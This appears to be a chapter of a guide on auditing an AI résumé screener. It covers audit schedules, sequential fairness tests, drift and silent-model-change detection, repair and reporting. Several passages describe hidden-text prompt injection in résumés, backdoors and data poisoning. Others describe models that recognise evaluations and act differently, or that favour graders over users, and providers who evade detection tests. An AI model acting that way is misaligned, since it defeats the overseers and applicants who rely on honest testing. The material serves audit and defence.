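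If each audit finds only half of the faults, auditing before release still leaves an average of 10,000 applications exposed, compared with 15,000 for faults that start at random times. The company must keep the old model running until the audit ends, so this part should take days, not months.

Fixed dates also give people time to prepare. A corrupt recruiter who knows that the auditor examines decisions every March could behave honestly in February. Choosing a random date within each quarter makes this harder and adds little exposure. If every audit succeeds, the average exposure for faults that start at random times rises from 5,000 applications to about 5,800.

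### Weighing the price of an audit

An audit that costs C dollars costs C/T a year. If f faults start each year, the system makes N decisions a year, and a fault does an average of h dollars of harm per decision while it lasts, then

yearly cost = C/T + f × N × h × T × (1/d − 1/2)

The second part is the harm from waiting, with the delay formula in a shorter form. Suppose an audit of the screener costs $20,000 and finds half of the faults, one fault starts every two years, and h is $2. (These figures are only for illustration.)

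| Interval | Audits | Harm from waiting | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | $20,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Six months | $40,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Three months | $80,000 | $15,000 | $95,000 |

The total cost is lowest when audits are about seven months apart. The best interval is proportional to the square root of the audit's price, so it doubles when the price quadruples. A narrower check that costs $5,000 and finds 40% of faults would bring the total to $40,000 if the company ran it every quarter, which is less than the total for any of the three schedules.

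Estimating h is the hard part, because most of the harm falls on applicants who never learn why the company rejected them. A company that counts only its own losses will choose too long an interval.

### Events that call for a new audit

An event-based schedule puts the effort where the risk has changed. The events below are the main ones for the screener.

| Re-audit event | What may have changed | What to test again |
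|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The latest decisions, honest or not, have entered the model | Training records, group outcomes and a small set of attacks |
| Replacement of the base model | Backdoors, biases and weaknesses that came with the download | All three exposures |
| New data source | Who can alter the training data | Provenance, permissions and a sample of the new records |
| New use, such as accounting posts | The applicants and the meaning of a good résumé | Errors and group outcomes for those posts |
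| Incident, such as a hidden instruction that worked | Confidence in the earlier tests | The exposure concerned, in every version still in use |
| Newly published attack | What attackers know | That attack, adapted to the screener |

The last event is easy to overlook because nothing inside the company has changed. Someone has to follow security news and decide which attacks matter. Smaller changes also call for a new audit, including edits to the model's standing instructions, the cut-off score or the hidden-text filter.

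A full audit after every small change would be wasteful. Before and after each change, the auditor can instead have the system score the fixed set of résumés already used to track bias. If clearly more recommendations flip between versions than between two runs of the same version, the change warrants a full audit.

An event-based schedule works only if someone notices each event and reports it. An outside auditor will not know that an engineer relaxed a filter unless someone tells them. The company therefore still needs audits on fixed dates to catch unreported events, and at each one the auditor should compare the system's change log with the events the company reported.

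### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

Continuous testing could catch faults that nobody reports. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditing to be an ongoing measurement of the risk that a system is breaking a stated constraint. This is difficult because ordinary significance tests are designed for a single look at the data.

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. If the company runs one on each week's new applications, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If it instead tests all the data collected so far each time, the chance grows more slowly because successive tests share data, but it still reaches about 13% after four equally spaced tests and 32% after 50. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who keeps checking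 an ordinary test forever will eventually get a false alarm.

One way to limit false alarms across repeated tests is to make each test stricter than the last, allowing a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in the first, 1.25% in the second and so on. The total chance then stays below 5%, but by the tenth test the allowed chance is about 0.005%, and only a very large difference would trigger an alarm.

### Auditing fairness by betting

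Sequential tests solve the problem by controlling the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the auditor looks. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe one in which an imaginary gambler bets that a system is unfair. She starts with $1 and bets on one pair of people at a time, one from each group. For the screener, each pair would be a man and a woman, and after each pair

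new money = old money × [1 + λ × (M − W)]

M is 1 if the screener recommends the man and 0 if it doesn't, W is the same for the woman, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the gambler sees the result. If the screener recommends men and women at equal rates, the gambler can't expect to gain from any bet. The chance that her money ever reaches 1/α dollars is then at most α, by Ville's inequality. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, the auditor stops and reports a gap when the gambler's money reaches $20.

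Suppose λ is 0.1. Her money grows by 10% when the screener recommends only the man, shrinks by 10% when it recommends only the woman, and stays the same when both get the same result. After three pairs in which only the man is recommended and one in which only the woman is, she has 1.1³ × 0.9 = $1.20. The table continues with an invented run in which the screener recommends about 10% of men and 8% of women.

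| Pairs so far | Only the man recommended | Only the woman recommended | Gambler's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44 | 38 | $1.21 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 70 | $4.43 |
| 1,500 | 135 | 111 | $3.23 |
| 2,000 | 186 | 145 | $11.59 |
| 2,500 | 232 | 178 | $28.72 |

Her money passes $20 before the 2,500th pair, about halfway through a quarter with 5,000 men and 5,000 women. That is typical for a gap of this size, and the chance of reaching $20 within the quarter is roughly 90%. With a gap of 1 point, the same bet would take more than a year on average to reach $20, because λ is too large for so small a gap. Chugg and colleagues adjust λ after each pair, using only earlier results, so they don't have to guess the right value in advance.

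They compared their betting method with repeated permutation tests, a common kind of significance test, on credit, census and insurance data. Betting kept the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level. Uncorrected repeated tests detected unfair models faster in a few cases, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. Tests with the ever-stricter limits kept false alarms down but took longer than betting to detect unfair models.

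The auditor has to adapt the method in two ways for the screener. First, a positive λ detects only a gap that favours men. To look for gaps in both directions, the gambler can split her money between two opposite bets, and the auditor stops if either half grows to 40 times its starting value. Second, the basic test covers gaps of any size, but the company's criterion is an impact ratio of at least 0.80. To test that criterion for women, the auditor can replace M − W with 0.8 × M − W. If the true ratio were 0.70 and the screener recommended 10% of men, this version would need about 7,400 pairs on average, which would take four to five months.

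The guarantee still holds when retraining changes the model, but a gambler who has bet λ = 0.1 through a quarter in which the model was fair will typically have about one cent left. If the next model has a 2-point gap, she will need about 6,400 pairs to reach $20, instead of the 2,500 she would need starting from $1. The auditor can restart her with $1 at each retraining and raise the target to $80, which keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm within 5%. She still has a roughly 80% chance of detecting the 2-point gap within the quarter.

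None of this fixes poor data. Applicants who don't state their sex can't be paired, so the test leaves them out, just as an ordinary impact ratio does.

### Letting the auditor change course

Auditors often test a few cases, find something odd and look for more like it. Ordinary statistics can't easily handle this because the auditor chooses the sample in response to the results. Zhou and colleagues extend betting-based testing to such audits. They test the claim that the system performs at or above some level in every subgroup of at least a given size. The auditor may switch subgroups at any time, as long as they draw each case at random from the chosen subgroup.

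Suppose the company claims that expert reviewers would agree with at least 90% of the screener's decisions for every major job type. An auditor who suspects the rate is only 70% for some job type can multiply the money by 0.3/0.1 = 3 for each disagreement and by 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 for each agreement. Four disagreements among the first eight accounting résumés would turn $1 into about $30, enough to reject the claim. Zhou and colleagues report firm conclusions from as few as 20 cases in some of their experiments.

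They also define a second bet that lets a system pass. If the auditor keeps choosing subgroups and the system keeps doing well, the evidence grows that this auditor's strategy won't find a failure. That supports a claim about the whole system only if the strategy would eventually find any failure that exists, so a weak auditor could pass a bad system even when the statistics are valid.

### Tests for drift

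Drift tests compare recent data with data from an earlier period. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a course chapter on AI systems that handle personal data, sets out four steps: choose two time windows, summarise the data in each, measure the difference, and check whether chance could explain it. The chapter cites a medical case in which overall accuracy did not reveal a large shift in the data during the COVID-19 pandemic, but a dedicated drift detector did.

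The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits the screener's scores. For every possible score, the auditor calculates the share of applicants at or below it in each quarter, and takes the largest difference between the two shares. With n applicants in each quarter, a difference above about

1.36 × √(2/n)

is significant at the 5% level. For 10,000 applicants the limit is 0.019. If the scores have a standard deviation of 12 and everyone's score rises by one point, the difference is about 0.033, so the test would usually notice.

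The population stability index works with categories. If a category's share was e in the earlier period and is a now, the index is

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

over all categories. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major shift. Suppose accounting posts grow from 10% to 25% of applications while warehouse posts fall from 60% to 45%. The index is 0.18, which deserves a look. But if the share of résumés with hidden text doubles from 1% to 2%, the index is only 0.007. A direct comparison of the two counts, 100 and 200 in 10,000, would show that the doubling is far too large to be chance. Auditors should therefore track rare but important features separately.

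Other methods monitor a continuous stream of data. ADWIN, for example, keeps a window of recent data and discards the older part when it differs too much from the newer part. A drift alarm from any method shows that something has changed, but it doesn't show whether the screener has become worse. The cause could be a new advertising campaign or an attack. The absence of drift is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because four résumés containing a trigger won't noticeably change any distribution.

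### Detecting silent model changes

A company that uses a model hosted by another firm may not know when the model changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the chatbot Grok on X received modified system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates. That year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic also degraded Claude's answers for weeks before the company noticed, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

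The company can easily check the screener's weights by comparing hashes, because it has the weights. If it rented servers from a firm that loads and runs the model, it would need a statistical test. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents one that compares text from the service with text from a trusted copy. The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, then checks whether answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources.

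With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed weights and watermarks hidden in the text, meaning that it detected a typical altered model about three times in four. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was unrelated to the test prompts. It had much less power against a mild form of compression. In 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Each check cost less than $1.

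Other methods aim at smaller changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a single letter, "x", and record the log probabilities the model gives to the likeliest first tokens of its reply. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers average them over several requests, before and after the suspected change:

S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

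They then shuffle the requests between the two periods many times. If few shuffles produce a difference as large as S, the model has probably changed. The table compares three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five models.

| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

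Gao and colleagues' test looks much weaker on this benchmark than in their own paper, partly because many of the alterations were tiny. The same researchers developed log probability tracking and designed the benchmark. The accuracy test did almost as well as log probability tracking, and their confidence intervals overlap. All three methods had trouble with LoRA fine-tuning, a realistic way to change a model.

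Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of them. No provider confirmed a specific change, so the number of false alarms is unknown. The researchers tried to limit false alarms by counting only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above a service's usual variation. An hourly test at the ordinary 5% level would have produced about 438 false alarms per service per year.

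Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, returned log probabilities. Their 2026 method needs only the text of the responses. It looks for prompts where two first tokens are almost tied as the model's top choice, because even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. To find these prompts, they send random prompts three times each at the lowest randomness setting and keep those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most services. They report accuracy similar to that of log probability tracking, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods.

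A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *SLICE* (2026) estimates the share it diverts from replies to prompts that ask for random output, since each model departs from randomness in its own way. The estimate is sequential, so the auditor can check it after every reply. A provider could evade all these tests by recognising the test prompts and answering them with the original model, so auditors should vary the prompts and mix them with ordinary traffic.

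### NIST's proof and what it leaves open

The debate about audit intervals now includes a mathematical argument that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) reaches this conclusion by adapting Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Apostol Vassilev is the lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, and NIST announced his result in a news release of 9 June 2026.

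Vassilev's proof covers attacks that arrive through the prompt of a chatbot or AI agent. It treats guardrails as checkers, programs that accept a statement only if they can verify a proof of it. Vassilev shows that for any checker, there is some true statement about prompts that it can't verify. He first assumes unlimited prompts and computing power, then extends the result to real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once.

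That theorem may not carry over to practical security. The unverifiable truth in its proof concerns the length of the shortest program that could produce a given prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. For example, a filter that rejected every résumé would stop every attack, although it would be useless. Nasr and colleagues succeeded against 12 published defences, which is more direct evidence that fixed defences fail.

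NIST draws three recommendations from the proof: search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails when one turns up, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have. The advice is sensible, but the proof doesn't give an interval. To choose between monthly and yearly tests, an auditor would need to know how many successful attacks exist, how hard they are to find and how soon someone will find one, and the proof doesn't show any of these. The proof also has no bearing on how often to check for poisoned records or transmitted bias.

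### A schedule for the screener

The three risks change at different speeds, so a single audit interval would be wasteful or too slow. Poisoned training data affects the model only when the company retrains it. New attacks can appear on any day. Bias can grow gradually, but each week's decisions provide new evidence of it.

| | Data poisoning | Adversarial inputs | Transmitted bias |
|---|---|---|---|
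| Before each retrained model goes live | Check the quarter's records by recruiter and phrase; compare the new model with the last by job type | Run about 20 attacks, including any that worked before | Score the fixed set of résumés and the paired versions |
| Between retrainings | Review edits to old decisions and job descriptions every month | Count hidden text and repeated passages every month | Run the betting test on live recommendations |
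| Once a year | Plant marked records in a copy; review all permissions | Run 299 new attacks | Hold the independent bias audit and compare the screener with its recruiters |
| Events that call for the full test sooner | New data source, new base model, suspected bribery | New attack, successful attack, changed filter or text extraction | New job type, changed cut-off, betting test reaches its target |

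The checks before release should take priority if money is short, because they can stop a fault before it affects any applicant. The company's own staff can run most of them, while the outside auditor reviews the results and chooses some of the samples. The yearly bias audit can also satisfy New York's one-year rule if the auditor is independent.

Each event needs a deadline as well as a test. The screener handles about 110 applications a day, so if the company takes two weeks to test a newly published attack, about 1,500 applications pass through before the test is done. If the company can't test sooner, recruiters can themselves read every résumé that contains hidden text until the result arrives.

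## Judging the findings, repairing faults and reporting

Each test on this schedule produces a number or a list of suspicious records. The auditor must then use that result to give the claim being tested one of three verdicts: pass, fail or insufficient evidence.

### One verdict for each claim

A claim passes if the evidence meets the acceptance criterion and the test could have revealed a failure. It fails if the evidence contradicts it. If the sample was too small, the test too weak or the data too incomplete, the verdict is "insufficient evidence".

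Suppose the company and the auditor agreed that the screener passes if the whole 95% interval for the women's impact ratio lies above 0.80 and fails if the whole interval lies below 0.80. If 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply and the screener recommends 500 of the men, the verdict depends on how many women it recommends.

| Women recommended | Impact ratio | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
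| 475 | 0.95 | 0.84 to 1.07 | Pass |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.71 to 0.91 | Insufficient evidence |
| 330 | 0.66 | 0.58 to 0.75 | Fail |

The auditor's check for data poisoning has to find all 29 planted sets of records. If it misses one, the verdict is insufficient evidence, because the check could also have missed real poisoning. A miss doesn't suggest that anyone poisoned the real data. A pattern of approvals that the company can't explain is a fail under the agreed criterion, even without proof of a bribe.

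One confirmed success among the 299 hidden-text attacks is also a fail under the agreed criterion, even though the true attack success rate could still be below 1%.

The company should decide beforehand what it will do if the evidence is insufficient, because otherwise it will be tempted to carry on as if the screener had passed. It could, for example, hide the scores from recruiters until the auditor reaches a conclusion. The auditor should also state what evidence would be enough to reach one.

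Separate verdicts let an auditor agree with a company on one point and disagree on another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

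### Why a combined score misleads

Some companies will want a single score for the whole system. Suppose version A of the screener blocks every attack but has an impact ratio of 0.70, while version B blocks 80% of attacks and has a ratio of 0.95. Averaging the two results on a 100-point scale gives A 85 and B 87.5. Giving attack blocking 60% of the weight puts A ahead, 88 to 86.

Which version ranks higher depends on the weights, and both scores look acceptable even though each version fails one claim. An applicant whom A treats unfairly gains nothing from its resistance to hidden text. A combined score also can't sensibly include a finding of insufficient evidence. Counting it as zero penalizes the company for an unanswered question, while leaving it out rewards the company for withholding data.

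### How a company can deceive an audit

An auditor's verdict is reliable only if the system and data it rests on are genuine. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A company could similarly give its auditor a fairer version of its screening system than the one it uses on applicants.

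To check that the test copy matches the live system, the auditor can pick several hundred past applications at random, run them through the copy and compare the results with the logged scores. If recommendations differ more often than they do between two runs of the same version, the copy is not the live system. Comparing hashes of the weights catches a swapped model, but not a change in the filters or instructions around it. The statistical tests for silent model changes also help here.

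Selecting the data can be even easier than swapping the system. Suppose the screener recommended 500 of 5,000 men and 380 of 5,000 women, a ratio of 0.76. Deleting the records of 250 rejected women, only 2.5% of the log, would raise the ratio to 0.80. To detect such deletions, the auditor can draw applicants from another source, such as the mail server that sends confirmations, and look for them in the log. A random sample of 119 applicants would have a 95% chance of including at least one whose record was deleted.

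A company can also train its model on the tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught a model to game alignment benchmarks, which measure whether it behaves as its developers intend. The screener's auditor should keep some attacks and résumés secret and replace them after each audit. If the screener does well on the old tests and poorly on new ones of similar difficulty, the company has probably tuned it to the old ones, perhaps without meaning to.

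### Models that recognise a test

Test results can mislead even when the company is honest, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, showed with OpenAI that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They also found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over the user's request. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the main reasons testing only the finished model is not enough.

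The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment could usually recognise a bias test when they ranked identical résumés. The screener reads one résumé at a time and outputs only a score, so it has fewer clues and less opportunity to reason about them. But it could still treat test résumés differently if they all came from one template or mentioned improbable employers.

The auditor can measure how easy the test résumés are to spot by training a simple classifier to tell 300 of them from 300 real ones. If the classifier does clearly better than chance on résumés it hasn't seen, the auditor should rewrite the tests. The hardest test to spot is a real résumé with one change, submitted through the ordinary application page among other applications. The company has to agree to this in advance without knowing the dates or the names, and someone outside recruitment has to delete the test applications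 before the next retraining.

### A limit on what questioning can prove

Suppose the auditor chooses the questions well, and the company then replaces the model with one that gives the same answers to those questions but different results for everyone else. How much could the gap between men and women change?

Let N be the number of applicants in each group and n the number whom the auditor tests from each. If the company can use a model that gives any answer it likes to the others, the possible values of the gap cover a range of

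2 × (1 − n/N)

With no tests, the gap between men and women could lie anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points, a range of 200 points. Testing 500 of 5,000 men and 500 of 5,000 women narrows the range only to 180 points. Choosing the applicants carefully doesn't narrow it further, because its width depends only on how many the auditor tests.

Augustin Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a company's models can fit any data, no way of choosing audit questions beats random sampling for estimating a gap in selection rates. Simpler models are easier to audit because their answers about some people limit the answers they can give about others. A fine-tuned language model is flexible enough that an auditor can reasonably assume it can fit any data.

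The order of events therefore matters. If the company records a hash of the model before it learns the questions, and the auditor then draws a random sample, the ordinary confidence interval applies to that model. The auditor can check on a random date that the live model still has the same hash. This check requires more than black-box access, because someone independent has to calculate the hash on the live server.

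### What New York's Comptroller found

These precautions matter little if companies can skip the audit without consequences. In December 2025 New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how New York City enforces its hiring law, Local Law 144. His office examined whether the city had an effective enforcement system from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

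According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's audit reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, and made 13 recommendations. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit. The Comptroller also criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper.

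The 17 instances are potential violations, and some employers may have had a good argument that the law did not cover their tools. Even so, the results of the two reviews differed sharply. If a yearly review had a 1 in 17 chance of catching each violation, independent of other years, the delay formula used for audit intervals would give an average wait of 16.5 years before a violation was caught.

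The law is partly responsible for the department's difficulty in detecting undisclosed tools. When a careers page has no notice, a regulator can't tell whether the employer is hiding a tool or doesn't use one. The city would have a better starting point if it asked a sample of employers directly or required software suppliers to list their customers.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Auditors usually depend on the company they examine for access, and often for payment. AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which more than 100 researchers and others signed in September 2026, proposes rules for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these rules, the companies would not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and payment would not depend on the findings. Evaluators would also have the access of a highly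 privileged employee, control over their own reports and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic and OpenAI both started such arrangements that autumn. The evaluators study dangers from very capable models, not hiring bias, but auditors in any field have to negotiate similar terms. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. A month later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

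| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can withhold from publication | Material in predefined categories, which Anthropic applies | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
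| What evaluators can disclose about limits | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and the effect |

Anthropic's terms give broader access than OpenAI's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that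 it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI's terms are a useful model in one respect. Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so an unfavourable result will reach people above the managers whose work Transluce examined.

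Publication is a problem at both companies. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

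Byrne's request suggests a reasonable compromise. A second reader who can see everything and answers to neither the company nor the auditor can check the reasoning without publishing trade secrets. For the screener, that reader could be a member of the company's board or a regulator.

Payment can also compromise an auditor's independence. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. A harsh report could put that large business relationship at risk. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over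 $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An auditor who might later sell their firm to the company they audit has a conflict of interest.

The company with the screener will probably have to pay its own auditor. It can reduce the conflict of interest by agreeing a fixed fee before testing, paying most of it in advance and promising not to cancel the contract over the findings. The auditor should not also sell the company recruitment software.

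### Removing a fault and testing again

When a claim fails, the company first has to limit the harm. It can turn off the recommendations while recruiters read the résumés themselves, or restrict the screener to job types the fault doesn't affect. It should also keep copies of the faulty model, its data and its logs, because a hurried repair can destroy evidence of how the fault arose.

Backdoors are especially hard to remove. Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that nobody yet knows how to remove one completely without damaging the model's normal performance. The methods they tested can reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain that no weaknesses remain. The methods fall into three groups, which for the screener would mean rejecting résumés that contain the invented certificate, deleting the certificate's name before the model reads the résumé, or changing the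 model so that it ignores the certificate.

The first two work only for a trigger that the auditor has identified, and a slightly different name may get past them. Changing the model may suppress its response to one name but not to similar ones. Discarding the affected model is usually safer if the company has a clean starting point.

| Source of the fault | Safer repair | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
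| Poisoned records from one quarter | Return to the last version trained before them, then retrain without them | The older version may have other faults |
| Downloaded base model | Choose another base model and fine-tune it on checked records | Every earlier test result lapses |
| Text extraction or a filter | Repair the software and keep the model | The repair may block honest applicants |
| Biased past decisions | Retrain on decisions that reviewers made without seeing names | The reviewers may share the bias |
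| Unknown | Replace the base model and have people recheck the records | The cause may still be in the records |

Rolling back to an earlier version is the fastest repair because the company can do it within hours. It fails if the earlier version has the same backdoor, so the auditor should test that version for the trigger before it goes live. A backdoor may also survive retraining if the company continues from the affected model, even if the new data are clean. The new version should start from the base model or from a version that predates the poison.

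Recruiters' decisions also need review, because the faulty scores influenced them. If the fault lasted a quarter, the company can rerun all 10,000 applications through the repaired screener and have recruiters reread every résumé whose recommendation changes. Some rejected applicants may deserve another chance. The company should correct these decisions before using them for training, or the fault could return through the feedback loop.

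The retest needs new cases as well as the ones that revealed the fault. Suppose a repair had no effect and 1% of attacks still work. There is a 5% chance that 299 new attacks will all fail, and a company that keeps ordering such retests until one comes out clean has a 23% chance of passing within five attempts. The auditor should therefore report every retest, not only the last.

### Repairs that cause other faults

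Repairing one weakness can make another worse. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to a classifier's training data so that it learns to resist small changes. In 2021 Han Xu and colleagues found that this can help some categories of image much more than others. Their model correctly labelled 93% of ordinary car pictures but only 65% of ordinary cat pictures. Under attack, it correctly labelled 67% of car pictures and 17% of cat pictures. The training data contained equal numbers of each, and a model with ordinary training did not show the same disparity.

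That experiment shows that average robustness can rise while some groups remain much less robust than others. Its groups were kinds of object, not people, so it doesn't prove that hardening the screener would hurt women. An auditor should calculate attack success rates and error rates for each group after such a repair.

Removing suspected poison could affect groups more directly. Suppose recruiters approved 500 of 5,000 men and 420 of 5,000 women, a gap of 1.6 percentage points. A label-consistency check then removes the most unusual approvals. If past bias has made approvals of women rarer, the check might remove 10 of the men's approvals and 42 of the women's. Approval rates in the remaining data would be 9.8% for men and 7.6% for women, a gap of 2.2 points, so a screener trained on that data would learn more bias.

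Filters can do similar harm. Some people add text descriptions to a PDF for screen readers, which read documents aloud to blind users. A hidden-text filter that rejects every such file could exclude disabled applicants. Repairing bias can also create a security problem, for instance if the company adds example résumés from an outside supplier without checking them for triggers.

Testing each repair separately won't reveal conflicts between repairs. So after the last repair, the auditor should repeat the main tests for data poisoning, adversarial inputs and training-data bias on the exact version that will go live.

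### What to put in the report

Two METR reports offer examples of good practice. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with the dates of the assessment and a statement about redactions, so readers know how current and how complete the public evidence is. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the adequacy of the company's information separately from the rigour of its analysis, which matters because a well-argued conclusion can still rest on weak evidence.

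For an earlier review, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that the review would depend on. The screener's auditor could ask a senior manager to sign a similar list, confirming, for example, that no other version of the screener handled applications. The signature identifies who is responsible if a statement turns out to be false, though it doesn't guarantee that the statement is true.

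The report should give the exact claims, versions, criteria and results, including failed tests and later repairs. A confidential annex should contain applicants' personal data and any attack texts that still work elsewhere.

### A sample report

**Audit of the résumé screener, December model**

The auditor tested the live system from 11 to 29 January, after the company recorded a hash of the model. The findings apply until the March retraining, or earlier if the company changes the base model, the cut-off score, the filters or the job types.

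| Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody used the latest quarter's records to plant a preference. | Pass | The check found all 29 planted sets. It flagged two phrases in the real records. Both named licences that the jobs require, and recruiters throughout the company favoured them. |
| The downloaded base model has no backdoor that wins recommendations. | Insufficient evidence | A scan found no trigger, but it can't detect triggers that are topics or tasks. The developer did not share its training data. |
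| Hidden text does not win a recommendation. | Fail; pass after repair | Four of 299 attacks worked (1.3%; 95% interval 0.4% to 3.4%). All four used the PDF's description field. Engineers stopped the software from reading that field, and none of 299 new attacks then worked (upper limit 1.0%). |
| The screener recommends each sex, race and ethnicity at similar rates. | Insufficient evidence | Women's impact ratio was 0.80 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.92) among 8,000 applicants of known sex. Another 2,000 did not state theirs. One ethnic group had a ratio of 0.80 with an interval of 0.59 to 1.09. |

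Changing only the name and pronouns also affected some results. In 10,000 pairs of résumés, the screener recommended only the man in 180 and only the woman in 120. This explains less than a third of the gap between men and women. The auditor has not established the cause of the rest.

After the repair, the auditor repeated the main tests for all three exposures and found no new fault. The audit did not cover backdoors that need several phrases at once, or applicants who can see their scores.

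The company gave the auditor the model, the training records and the logs. Company staff ran the tests on personal data, using code the auditor had checked. The company paid the auditor a fixed fee and has no other business with it. The public version of this report omits the wording of the attacks, but the omission does not affect any verdict.

| Action | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hide scores from recruiters until the bias claim passes | Head of recruitment | Immediately |
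| Reread résumés that used the PDF description field since December | Head of recruitment | 12 February |
| Ask applicants for their sex and ethnicity on a separate, optional form | Data protection officer | 15 February |
| Compare the base model with a second public model | Lead engineer | Before the March retraining |
| Test whether employment gaps explain the lower scores for women | Outside auditor | Before the March retraining |
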